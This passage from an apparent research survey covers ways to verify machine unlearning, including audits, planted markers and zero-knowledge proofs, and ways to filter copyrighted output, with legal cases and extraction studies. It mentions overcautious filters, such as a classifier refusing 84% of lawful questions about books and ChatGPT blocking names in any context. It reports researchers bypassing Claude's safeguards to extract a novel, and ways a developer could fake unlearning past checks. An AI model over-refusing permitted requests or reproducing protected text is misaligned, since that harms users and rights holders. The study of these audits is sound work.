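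In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) showed that a model can fail this test even if it was never trained on the forgotten data. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used four simplified methods to make it forget ten random pictures. The first continued training on the remaining pictures. The second, pruning, removed some weights. The third, selective synaptic dampening, shrank the weights that mattered most for the forgotten pictures. The fourth trained the model on random labels for those pictures. For comparison, they also retrained from scratch without the ten pictures, once with half as many steps and once with a different batch size. The table gives the share of trials in which each test rejected the model.

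| Model | Two-sample test, no difference allowed | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained with half the steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained with another batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

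The two-sample test was statistically correct here, because changing the batch size or the number of steps does change the models that training produces. But the photographer wants to know about her pictures, and a retrained model that never saw them should pass. The choice of distance also mattered. With no difference allowed, tests using three of the four distances that Ribero and colleagues tried rejected every model in every trial, while the test using the fourth rejected few.

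Their solution is a *relative test*, which adds the original model to the comparison. It starts from the assumption that

distance(unlearned, retrained) ≤ distance(unlearned, original)

and rejects a model only if there is significant evidence against this. Both retrained models passed. Among the approximate methods, only random labels did.

Passing is a modest achievement, because a model that had moved only 60% of the way from the original to the retrained model would pass. A method could also damage the model so badly that it ended up far from both, and then it would hardly matter which was slightly nearer. Ribero and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the methods, because their implementations were so simple.

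Ribero (2026) presents the test to a wider audience in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* and adds that changing a model's current settings alone can never make it perfectly forget data. This claim goes beyond the underlying research, because the proof by Yu and colleagues does not cover methods that also use the retained data.

Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a test result for one model may not apply to another. They used gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forget set, on a Llama model with eight billion weights. Gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted replies by 14.9 when the model had learned them in the first stage of fine-tuning, but only by 2.9 when it had learned them in the last. A developer that cites a published test of its method should therefore show that its own model has a similar training history.

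The relative test needs a retrained model, which is often too expensive to produce for the largest language models. Some researchers therefore count material as unlearned once the model stops revealing it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", accepts that comparison with a retrained model is often infeasible but objects to changing the definition. It recommends that researchers either name and justify a substitute for the retrained model or call the result something else, such as non-disclosure.

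### Guessing which data a model forgot

The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues does not need a retrained model as a reference. If unlearning works, models that learned and then forgot different data should end up alike, so nobody should be able to tell from a finished model which data it forgot. The auditor sets aside a pool of data, divides it into batches, and repeats three steps:

1. A random half of the batches joins the data that will stay, and the program trains a model on both.
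2. The program unlearns every batch from the pool that it used.
3. The auditor examines the finished model and guesses which batches it forgot and which it never saw. The auditor may skip doubtful batches, but must name equally many of each kind.

After perfect unlearning, the auditor would be right about half the time. Anything reliably better than that rules out small values of ε. In the simplest case there are two batches, one of which the model forgot. If the auditor picks the right one with probability p, then

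ε ≥ ½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

The factor of one half appears because each of the two possible models can differ from the same retrained model by ε, so they can differ from each other by 2ε. An auditor who is right 90% of the time has shown that ε is at least 1.1, and being right 99.9% of the time raises that lower bound to only 3.5.

Larger bounds require many guesses at once. For methods without a certificate, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used a pool of 4,500 pictures from the CIFAR-100 collection, treated each picture as its own batch, and guessed 3,000 of them per run. The chance of getting 60% of 3,000 guesses right by luck is less than one in a trillion trillion, so an auditor with modest accuracy can rule out large values of ε.

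With 95% confidence, ε was at least 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by training on the retained pictures, and at least 81.5 for training on the retained pictures alone. A guarantee with ε that large would be meaningless. Checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem, because after gradient ascent the model classified 59% of the pictures it was supposed to forget correctly, close to its 54% on new pictures and far below its 92% on retained ones.

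The worst result, 142.5, came from a Hessian-based method that does have a certificate. Its proof requires a convex loss, which the image classifier doesn't have, so the certificate did not apply. A photographer who received such a certificate would have to know which conditions it depends on and whether the developer's model meets them.

The audit gave bounds close to zero for two methods whose certificates did apply, but this supports them less than it seems to. Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided the pool into only six batches for these methods, because larger batches are easier to detect when each picture leaves little trace. By their formula, six batches and 100 runs can't produce a bound above about 3.2, even if every guess is right. For one of the two methods, the bound also stayed near zero when they loosened the certificate to ε = 100,000, which guarantees nothing. Either the method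 removes data far more thoroughly than its certificate requires, or the audit is too weak to detect when it doesn't. The reason to trust these methods is the mathematical proof, which the audit did not contradict.

The results also varied with the data. On a network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, the bound was 0.17 for gradient ascent and 16 for training on the retained roles. Both experiments used tiny models, and the audit covers only guarantees with δ = 0.

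The auditor also needs enough access to run the developer's training and unlearning programs repeatedly, and must know the starting weights and the order of the data. Testing each method without a certificate took 60 rounds of training and unlearning, 50 to calibrate the guesses and ten to score them. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, 60 rounds would cost about $3.7 billion, based on the earlier estimate of $62 million to train it once. Even then, the auditor would have tested the method on new models, not on the one the photographer complained about.

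### Why the weights cannot prove removal

A method that passes every such test doesn't help the photographer if the developer never ran it. Examining the model's weights may not reveal whether the developer did, because different data can produce the same weights, as Thudi and colleagues showed. A training step depends only on the average of the updates from a batch. Updates of 1 and 3 have the same average as updates of 2 and 2, so if the photographer's picture contributed the 3, a batch without her picture could have changed the weight by the same amount. If such a substitute batch exists for every step that used her picture, training without the picture could have produced the same weights, and an expert who sees only the weights cannot tell which happened.

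The assumption about every step is the most questionable. A real update consists of millions or billions of numbers, and substitutes match it only approximately. Thudi and colleagues found close matches for standard models and datasets, with errors small enough to pass as the rounding differences that any auditor has to tolerate. Close matches may be harder to find for a large language model, but an auditor would have to rule them out before accepting weights as proof.

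A log of the training run is not enough to verify unlearning. Proof-of-learning, which lets an auditor replay parts of a run from saved checkpoints, was designed to catch someone who stole a finished model and would have to invent its whole training history. A developer pretending to unlearn the photographer's picture already has the real history and would only have to change the entries that mention the picture.

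The data owner can still object even if the weights could have come from training without her picture, because an honest retraining run would almost never choose exactly the substitute batches and so would almost certainly end at different weights. Certified unlearning accounts for this by comparing how likely each result is under unlearning and under retraining. But those probabilities are properties of the procedures, so nobody can determine them from a single finished model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to establish both that the unlearning procedure removes the data's influence and that the developer carried it out.

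### Markers planted before training

The photographer can still look for evidence that the developer did *not* remove her data, especially if she prepared before training. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for services that train a classifier on data their users upload. The test resembles a canary, but it gives the model a behavior that the user can check for later.

Each participating user secretly chooses a small random pattern of pixels and a random label. The user adds the pattern to some of their own pictures, gives those pictures the chosen label, and uploads everything. A model trained on this data learns to answer with that label whenever a picture contains the pattern, and otherwise works almost as before. After asking for deletion, the user sends the service new pictures with the pattern and counts how often it returns the chosen label.

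Suppose the model gives that label for 90% of marked pictures if it has learned the pattern, and for 10% if it hasn't. Thirty queries would produce about 27 hits or about three, which are easy to tell apart. In experiments, Sommer and colleagues marked half of each participant's data and needed 30 queries to bring both kinds of error below one in 1,000. The test worked on pictures and text, with four kinds of network, and when only 5% of users took part. Three existing defenses against hidden patterns weakened the signal, but not enough to defeat the test.

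These error rates assume that the user controls enough of the training data, including the labels, and that the service does not know who is asking. A photographer whose pictures reach a developer through an agency's website has little control over labels, and 200 pictures among billions would leave a much fainter trace. Sommer and colleagues suggest that a regulator such as the FTC could recruit volunteers and give them the software. This would test whether a company generally honors deletion requests, but not whether it honored the photographer's.

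The absence of a marker can also be misleading. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *TAPE*, edited a model that recognizes handwritten digits until it no longer responded to the marker. Its accuracy on the user's real data was still about 80%. They conclude that such a test confirms only the removal of the marked samples. The model did about as well on digits it had never seen, so the 80% figure doesn't prove that the real data remained. But the experiment shows that a model can lose its response to a marker much faster than it loses ordinary knowledge, so the marker's absence after an approximate edit is poor evidence that the user's other data was removed. The problem is smaller if the developer really retrained the model, since retraining removes both the marker and the real data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also cite research in which a dishonest provider could defeat tests of this kind.

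### Checking outputs and checking inside

Other tests don't use markers. TAPE compares a model's outputs before and after unlearning and trains a second network to reconstruct the forgotten pictures from the difference. The better the reconstruction, the more information unlearning is supposed to have removed. The test works with the user's actual data and needs no preparation, but like Athena it relies on outputs that the developer supplies.

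Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show that a provider can satisfy checks based on outputs without removing the data's influence from the model. They propose to look at the model's internal representations instead, the lists of numbers that each layer computes on the way to an answer. The auditor runs the original and the unlearned model on the forgotten pictures and makes four comparisons:

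- whether different units inside the network become active
- how far each picture's representation has moved
- whether the picture still has the same nearest neighbors among a set of reference pictures
- whether it still lies close to pictures of the same kind

Any update changes a model somewhat, so the auditor makes the same comparisons for an equal number of retained pictures. The auditor accepts the claim only if at least two of the four measures changed significantly more for the forgotten pictures than for the retained ones.

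In tests on image classifiers, the check was correct in 98.9% of cases when the request concerned a whole category, such as one person's face, and 94.9% when it concerned individual pictures. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions that Zhou and colleagues built to pass output checks. It also rejected most models that had only been trained for longer or had unlearned something else.

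Zhou and colleagues scored the check as correct whenever it accepted a model on which an unlearning method had actually been run, regardless of how well the method worked. The check accepted the results of one such method, selective synaptic dampening, more than 93% of the time. In Ribero and colleagues' experiment, a simplified version of the same method failed the relative test in every trial. Passing the internal check is therefore evidence that someone ran a method, but not that the method worked. Xue and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which a model passed one verification criterion and failed another.

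The check is also weak at detecting partial removal. When the developer removed only three quarters of the pictures it was asked to remove and then retrained, the check still accepted 65% of the claims about individual pictures. It accepted 4% when the developer removed only a quarter.

The auditor doesn't need to see the weights or the training logs, which makes the check easier for a company to agree to. But the developer has to hand over some of the training pictures it retained, as well as the forgotten ones. The auditor also needs the original model, so the developer has to keep a copy that still reflects the pictures the photographer wants removed. Both models have to run in software that reports their internal states, and the method assumes those reports are truthful. Zhou and colleagues tested three collections of pictures, and each request in the main experiments covered a tenth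 of the data. They leave generative models to future work. Removing a single photographer's pictures from an image generator would cause a far smaller change inside the model.

### A proof for every step

A cryptographic proof avoids many of these problems because it concerns the procedure and not its traces. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, worked out a complete protocol. They start from the observation that proving the unlearning step alone would not be enough. A developer could begin with a model it had secretly trained on something else, or put the deleted record back a week later. Their protocol therefore follows the model through its whole history:

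1. **Agreement.** The developer and the data owners settle on a way to choose the starting weights, a training method and an unlearning method. The unlearning method can be full retraining or an approximate edit.
2. **Commitment.** The developer publishes hashes of four things: the weights, the working information that the methods need, the list of training records, and the list of removed records. Each record carries an identifier for the person who contributed it.
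3. **Proof of training.** Whenever the developer adds data, it publishes new hashes and proves that the agreed method produced the new weights. It also proves that none of the added records is on the removed list.
4. **Proof of unlearning.** When an owner asks for deletion, the developer moves her record from the training list to the removed list and runs the unlearning method. It then proves that it did both correctly. No record can ever leave the removed list.
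5. **Receipt.** The owner receives the new hashes, the proof, and a short chain of further hashes that connects her record to the removed list. She recomputes the chain and compares the result with the published hash. Since the developer has proved that the two lists have no record in common, hers cannot be on the training list.

The data owner never sees the weights or anyone else's data. The promise that her record will stay out depends on someone checking every later update, so checking her own receipt isn't enough. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a trusted auditor could check the updates for all owners.

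A developer provably cannot cheat the protocol without breaking the underlying cryptography. The main obstacle is how long the proofs take. The first experiment used linear regression, one of the simplest models, on 100 records of ten numbers each. Proving the training took four and a half minutes. Proving the removal of ten records by retraining took almost five minutes, and checking that proof took nearly two. For a neural network with a single hidden layer of four neurons, proving the training took 24 minutes. The receipt itself took less than a second.

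Faster proofs could replace the ones used in the paper. It names the system behind Kaizen as a candidate, but even Kaizen is far too slow for large language models. The paper also discusses attested hardware, but data owners would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

Approximate methods are faster to prove. Eisenhofer and colleagues could prove an edit by gradient ascent in 53 seconds, less than a fifth of the time for retraining. But the version of gradient ascent that Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 had an ε of at least 79.5. The photographer could therefore receive a valid proof that the developer ran an unlearning method, even though the method doesn't work. The protocol leaves the choice of method to the parties, so she would need independent evidence that the method works before agreeing to it.

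### Newer proof systems

A developer who controls the order of the data may also be able to manipulate retraining. *ZK-APEX* (2025) argues that a developer could retrain on remaining records whose updates imitate those of the removed ones and still produce a valid proof. Eisenhofer and colleagues derive all random choices from a seed fixed in the public settings, but this helps only if the developer couldn't try many seeds and keep a convenient one.

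*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a *verifiable random function*, rather than the developer, to select the records for each batch. The function's results look random, the developer can't influence them, and anyone can check them afterwards. The developer is therefore very unlikely to get a substitute batch whenever it needs one.

Near-duplicates remain a problem, because a near-copy of the photographer's picture gives any batch almost the same update as the original would. Wang and colleagues therefore have the developer prove how similar each record's update is to the removed record's, and they flag those that are too similar. Somebody then has to decide what to do with the flagged records, since a flagged picture might be a stolen copy of the photographer's work or another person's picture of the same harbor.

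Their system also handles more precise requests. The developer commits to a table of bits that switch individual pieces of data on or off during training. A bit can switch off a whole picture, its label, or only the pixels that show somebody's face. Because the dataset stays the same size, other owners can't tell what was removed or how much. The developer still has to retrain the model and prove every step, and the system assumes owners hand over their data directly.

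Other recent work does not try to prove retraining. *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025) considers models that people have personalized on their own devices, where the provider requests the removal and the device's owner has to prove it. According to the paper, proving even moderate-scale training takes orders of magnitude more computing resources than proving that a model produced a particular output, and is not feasible on a phone. *ZK-APEX* addresses the same problem by proving an approximate edit instead. This takes fewer resources, but tests like the ε audit are then needed to assess how much information the edit removes.

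### Copies and hidden models

A valid proof covers only the records on the developer's lists. As with any retraining, a cropped copy of the photographer's picture from a fan's blog could stay in the data. The photographer would still get a correct receipt, because the copy has a different hash and contributor. To prevent this, the developer would also have to prove that it had searched the committed data for similar pictures. Pictures from the open web usually have no identified contributor, so nobody would receive a receipt for them.

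The proof also covers only one set of weights, so the developer could run the whole protocol on one model and answer its customers with another. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem to *verifiable inference*, in which the developer proves for each answer that it came from the committed weights. Such proofs take much less computation than proofs of training, but a busy chatbot would need an enormous number of them. An auditor could instead demand proofs for a random sample of answers, provided the developer didn't know in advance which ones.

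Proofs of unlearning show that a new model exists and how the developer made it, but they can't show that the developer deleted the old one. Even if every answer came with a proof, the developer could keep the old weights and go on using them internally.

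## Filtering what a model outputs

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and filter what users receive. A filter takes effect immediately, and the developer can add another work to it without retraining the model.

### Where filters sit and what they compare

Software can check a prompt before the model writes anything and refuse requests that name a protected character or a particular person, but users can often get a copy of a work without naming it. A slightly later check examines the model's internal representations once it has processed the prompt. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognize the internal patterns that precede copying from five novels, and the user gets a refusal if the classifier detects them.

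Other filters work during generation and can block each new token or make it less likely. The last kind examines the finished reply, so it has the most text to compare, but the service cannot show the reply while the model is writing it.

The simplest comparison checks for identical strings. A looser one counts the edits separating two texts, or compares fingerprints of pictures as a copyright registry would. A second model can also compare the meaning of texts by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. Someone must then decide how much similarity is too much. Alshehyari and colleagues measured the similarity between passages from unrelated books and set the limit so that only about one unrelated pair in 1,000 should exceed it. That works for comparing a reply with one known passage, but if a developer compared each reply with a million passages, a reply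 unrelated to any of them would exceed the limit for about 1,000.

### One exact-match filter, step by step

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has one of the best-known filters. In June 2022 the company let users block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces, as GitHub's *Preview* (2022) recounts. The check works roughly like this:

1. The model writes a suggestion.
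2. The software takes the suggestion with the code around it, about 150 characters, and looks for it in an index of all public projects on GitHub.com.
3. If it finds a match and the user or their employer has turned blocking on, it shortens or discards the suggestion.
4. If they allow matches, the editor shows the suggestion together with every project that contains the code, an option that GitHub (2023) added later.

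Typically, fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code on GitHub, according to GitHub's *Code referencing*. The index used to find matches excludes private projects and code hosted elsewhere, so blocking matches doesn't protect a programmer who publishes only on her own website. Some Copilot products don't support blocking, according to GitHub's *Find matching code*.

GitHub had not published the exact algorithm when Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a similar filter for ordinary text. Their filter, MemFree, checks every token against a huge corpus, which requires a very fast search. They used a *Bloom filter*, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each ten-token sequence in the corpus, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the software sets those bits to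 1. To check a new sequence, it looks at the positions that the same functions pick. If any bit is 0, the sequence is certainly not in the corpus. If all are 1, it probably is, although other sequences may have set the same bits. The probability of such a false alarm is about

(1 − e^(−hn/m))ʰ

where n is the number of stored sequences, m is the number of bits and h is the number of hash functions. Ten bits per sequence and seven functions give about 0.8%.

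Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether the token would complete a sequence stored in its Bloom filter. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero, and the model generates a different one. For an 800-gigabyte corpus, the filter took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes if it stored only sequences that occur repeatedly. Models mostly memorize repeated text, so the smaller filter would cover most of what they memorize, but it would not cover an essay that appears on one website.

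### Near copies, paraphrases and lawful quotations

MemFree prevents any stored sequence from appearing in the output, but the model can still produce text that any reader would recognize as a copy. Sometimes the model changed about one token in ten and otherwise followed the original. Ippolito and colleagues also found that Copilot's filter let through copied code with small errors or different capitalization, even when nobody was trying to get around it. They found up to twice as much memorized text when they counted close copies as well as exact ones.

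One way to filter outputs is to rewrite copied passages. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, which searches a finished reply for long quotations, has a second model reword them, and checks again. If a long quotation remains after several attempts, the system can refuse to answer. In a test on news articles, BloomScrub cut the longest overlap with an original from 542 characters to 54, while instructing the model not to copy left it at 542.

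BloomScrub's guarantee covers only word-for-word quotations. The system paraphrases those quotations, so it could output a reworded version of the photographer's essay, which might still infringe her copyright. Paraphrases are also harder to detect. *ISACL* (2025) tested a detector that reads a model's internal states and found it less accurate on paraphrased text than on literal copies.

Alshehyari and colleagues compared methods on a Llama model with eight billion weights that they had made memorize the five novels. Without protection, the model's continuations reproduced on average 26% of the reference passage in long word-for-word stretches. Their token-by-token method trains a small second model on the novels and subtracts its preferences:

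final score of a token = main model's score − λ × second model's score

This brought the figure down only to between 19% and 20%, however large they made λ. The classifier that reads internal representations reduced it to 3%. It also nearly eliminated close retellings, but by refusing 84% of questions about events in the books. The benchmark counts those refusals as successes, although a reader who asks how Jonathan Harker first met Count Dracula might only want a short, lawful summary. In an earlier calibration, the classifier had also wrongly flagged 11% of harmless inputs.

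Exact matching also blocks lawful text, because names, titles and stock phrases can be long enough to trigger it. It compares only text, not the user's purpose, so it treats a critic who quotes three sentences from the photographer's essay in a review the same as someone copying it. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) therefore tests chatbots on public domain books as well as copyrighted ones. If a chatbot reproduces neither, its low rate of reproducing copyrighted books may only mean that it rarely reproduces any text.

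### Limiting the probability of a copy

Some researchers have tried to avoid comparing texts altogether. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed *near access-freeness*, which compares a model with a "safe" one that never saw the work. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and let safe_C(y | x) be the same probability for a model trained without work C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every work, prompt and output,

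log₂( p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x) ) ≤ k

Adding up the probabilities of all outputs that are substantially similar to C gives

p(copy of C | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(copy of C | x)

Suppose a model that never saw the photographer's essay has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁵, of producing a certain passage from it. With k = 10, the protected model's probability of producing that passage is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. With k = 50, the limit is 1, so the guarantee places no restriction on how often the model produces the passage.

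Because training a separate safe model for every work would be impossible, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. At least one of these two models was therefore not trained on the essay. A filter then draws a reply from the full model and computes its probability under all three models. If the reply is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under the full model as under either of the others, the filter rejects it and draws again. Rejections weaken the guarantee slightly. If the filter rejects half of all replies, the real limit is k + 1.

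The main criticism is that copyright law does not test for closeness in this sense. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue that such measures forbid both too much and too little. The law lets anyone use facts and ideas and encourages some uses of protected expression, but the filter could reject a reply for reporting a fact that appeared only in the photographer's essay. It would also pass a word-for-word copy if a fan had reposted her essay and the two versions landed in different halves, because both safe models would have learned it. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, cites the legal scholars' objection that a copyist cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the work from another source. Vyas and colleagues leave open whether courts will accept their definition.

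Cohen objects that near access-freeness limits each reply separately, so a user who asks many questions can in principle recover a work a few bits at a time. He proves that some models satisfy the definition and still let users obtain training text word for word. These models are artificial, and he accepts that the definition may be useful in many ordinary settings.

A newer version avoids splitting the data. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) trained a small safe model only on openly licensed text. At each token, their program mixes the safe model's predictions with those of a stronger model and limits how far the mixture may depart from the safe model's predictions. The method closed up to 75% of the measured gap in copying between the two models, and with a 70-billion-weight Llama model it took about 1.1 times as long.

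Its formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Vijayavallabh (2026) points out in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* that the allowance grows with every token. At the recommended setting of 3 units per token, a 200-token reply may use 600 units, but 160 are enough to make copying a typical 50-token passage from a protected book certain. The guarantee did not limit the probability of copying any of the 758 passages Vijayavallabh tested. At 0.5 units per token, it limits that probability to at most 63% for the typical passage, but the output was then no better than the safe model's own, as judged by other language models. An owner told that a chatbot is "provably" protected therefore needs to know what probability of copying her work the proof allows.

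### Three filters in use

Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic over song lyrics and asked the court for an order covering both outputs and training. Anthropic replied that any full lyrics its chatbot had produced were "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'", according to *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* (TorrentFreak). Around New Year 2025, the two sides settled part of the dispute when Anthropic agreed to keep its existing "guardrails" against reproducing lyrics and apply them to future models, according to *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024).

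The publishers may notify Anthropic in writing if they think the guardrails are failing. Anthropic must then investigate quickly and either explain what it will do or state that it will do nothing, according to PPC Land's *Concord Music and Anthropic reach partial agreement in copyright infringement case*. Under this procedure, the publishers have to discover failures themselves. The *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order* (2025) also describes the purpose of the guardrails only as something Anthropic "asserts".

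The guardrails later helped the publishers' case. The court at first dismissed their claim that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, partly because the publishers had not shown that the company knew of any, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). When the publishers tried again, the court let the claim proceed based on allegations about the guardrails, Loeb & Loeb reported that October. If courts treat a filter as evidence that a company knew about copying, companies have a reason not to examine closely what their filters catch.

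The dispute over training continues. In April 2026, three suits over lyrics were pending against Anthropic, and both sides in the first were asking for a decision without a trial, according to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). EFF filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request at the end of August (*Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026).

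OpenAI's video app Sora 2 shows how much depends on whether owners must opt out or opt in. When the app launched in autumn 2025, users could generate videos of copyrighted characters unless the owners opted out. The film studios' association objected that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility. Three days after the launch, chief executive Sam Altman announced a switch to opt-in, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reported his warning that some protected material might still get through. OpenAI could make the switch within days because it changed which characters the app would draw and did not involve retraining the model.

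ChatGPT's blocked names are a cruder case. In late 2024, users noticed that the chatbot stopped with an error whenever it was about to write one of a handful of names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had been a whistleblower. According to TechSpot, OpenAI responded by filtering his name. Several others on the list had also complained about false statements. Because the filter blocked the names in any context, it affected everyone who shared them. It also let the public work out who had complained.

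Willison (2024) noted that the block applied only to the ChatGPT apps. Software companies that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface could still generate the names. OpenAI soon unblocked one name, "David Mayer", but others still caused errors in December 2024, as The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported.

### What deployed models have reproduced

Commercial chatbots have reproduced long passages despite their filters. *Extracting books from production language models* reports tests of four of them in August and September 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, both without the researchers bypassing any safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter,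 at 4.0%.

These figures are the highest from particular runs on a very famous book, and the companies have since released newer models. The experiments covered 13 books, and most recovered 10% or less. But even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, longer than many essays a photographer might write. The count also left out passages that retold the plot with the same characters in different words.

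### What a clean test result supports

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts that represent its normal use and finds no violation. If each prompt has a probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in N prompts is (1 − p)ᴺ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / N

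An auditor who finds no violations in 1,000 prompts can infer that the true violation rate is below about 0.3%. A service that answers 100 million prompts could still commit up to 300,000 violations at that rate. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million results without a violation.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor detects every violation. If the auditor's software detects only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3 / (N × s). Software that misses half of all paraphrases can only support a limit of 0.6%.

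The hardest condition to meet is that the prompts be representative. The auditor would need a random sample of real prompts, which only the company has, and even that would provide very little information about one owner. If one prompt in a million concerns the photographer's essays, 1,000 random prompts have about a 0.1% chance of including even one. The auditor can write prompts about her essays instead, but the limit then applies only to prompts of that kind. Vijayavallabh notes the same restriction in his own audits, each of which covers one fixed set of prompting conditions. A sample of ordinary use also can't measure how well the filter withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it.

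A clean result also applies only to the system as it was tested, and the developer may change the model, the list of protected works or the matching threshold on any day. *Extracting books* kept its tests within about a month for this reason. Even a single version needs repeated tests, because GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled the identical one. Results don't carry over between products either. Testing the blocked names in the ChatGPT app would not have shown how the programming interface handled them.

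The developer could publish a commitment to each version of the model and filter, so that an auditor knows when to test again. Unannounced tests with fresh prompts would make it harder for the developer to tune the filter to the test.

Output filters can't be enforced on downloaded weights, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out. *Extracting books* cites an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B, a model with downloadable weights, reproduced the entire first Harry Potter novel almost word for word.

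### Whether suppression honors an owner's wishes

Vyas and colleagues make the clearest case for accepting filters. They argue that a model whose weights encoded its entire training set might still respect copyright if it never produced anything similar to the protected works. Copyright protects an author's expression, and readers encounter that expression only in outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues add that making a model forget a work completely would also remove facts that American copyright law lets anyone use. A reliable filter may therefore be enough for a newspaper that mainly fears losing readers to a chatbot.

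Others argue that the owner objected to the use of her work, and a filter leaves that use in place. The Munich court's rulings for GEMA support this position because they treat the weights as containing copies. The Concord publishers kept contesting the training, so they evidently did not regard guardrails as enough. Filters can also require further use of the work. The developer has to keep the photographer's essays, or at least fingerprints of them, to know what to block, and the token-by-token method in CopyShield requires training another model on the essays.

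A filter also works only as long as the developer keeps running it. A model retrained without an owner's essays stays free of them, but a developer can later switch off a filter without telling her. An owner who accepts a filter can reasonably ask for its measured failure rate and which products it covers.

For some complaints, though, suppression works better than removal. ChatGPT had invented the claim about Hood's imprisonment, so OpenAI had no false record to delete from the training data. Retraining without the true reports about him might even have made the chatbot more likely to invent something.

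## Conflicts between data owners, users, developers and auditors

Honoring a data owner's wishes is harder when several people have a say over the same item. Suppose the photographer's harbor picture shows a fisherman mending a net. She withdraws it from her agency because she no longer wants AI companies to use it. The fisherman, who never agreed to appear in a dataset, wants the picture erased. The agency sold a developer a training license for it last year, and a newspaper that once printed it keeps a copy in its online archive. A museum uses the developer's current model to make its displays and wants the model left unchanged.

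### Who decides about one picture

The photographer's contract with the agency mostly determines whether she can still stop the developer. If the contract lets her block only new sales, the developer can keep using the picture until its license expires. An opt-out wouldn't help her, because it restricts only developers who have no license. If she and the agency disagree, a civil court decides.

The fisherman's claim doesn't depend on that contract, because the agency could license the photographer's copyright but not the fisherman's rights under data protection law. If the developer relies on its legitimate interests to justify using the picture, the fisherman can object. Unless the developer has overriding grounds, a data protection authority can then order it to erase the picture, even though it has paid for it.

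The newspaper has stronger grounds to keep the picture, because EU law limits the right to erasure where a publisher needs the material for freedom of expression. The picture may well stay in the archive, where the next crawler can find it. To keep it out of future training data, the developer would have to store a digital fingerprint of the picture, and perhaps of the fisherman's face, even though he asked the company to hold less data about him.

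His request can also conflict with the photographer's. If she sues over copies the developer made before it had a license, she needs those copies as evidence. Data protection law exempts data needed for legal claims from erasure, so her lawsuit could delay the deletion for years. The developer could reduce the conflict by moving the picture to storage that only the court's expert can open, which would at least keep it out of training.

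The museum, as a user, has the least say. Retraining changes the images a model generates from the same prompt, so the museum might have to redo its work, but it has grounds to complain only if its contract promised a stable version. A regulator might still consider the effect on such users when deciding whether retraining is proportionate.

No one considers all of these claims together. In practice the developer decides first, although it has an interest in the outcome. If it rejects the fisherman's claim, he can't tell whether the reason was the license, the lawsuit or a careless search.

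### Audits and deletions that expose other people

An auditor who checks whether the developer unlearned the fisherman's picture may learn something about people who never asked for anything. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, prove this for audits that rely only on questioning the model. They consider a developer that carries out just a share η of the necessary edit:

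new weights = old weights + η × Δ

Δ is the change that honest unlearning would make. The auditor looks for differences between this model's answers and those of an honestly unlearned one. But questions that reveal the missing part of the edit also tend to reveal whether similar records are still in the training data. Leaving out error terms that shrink as the training set grows, the result is

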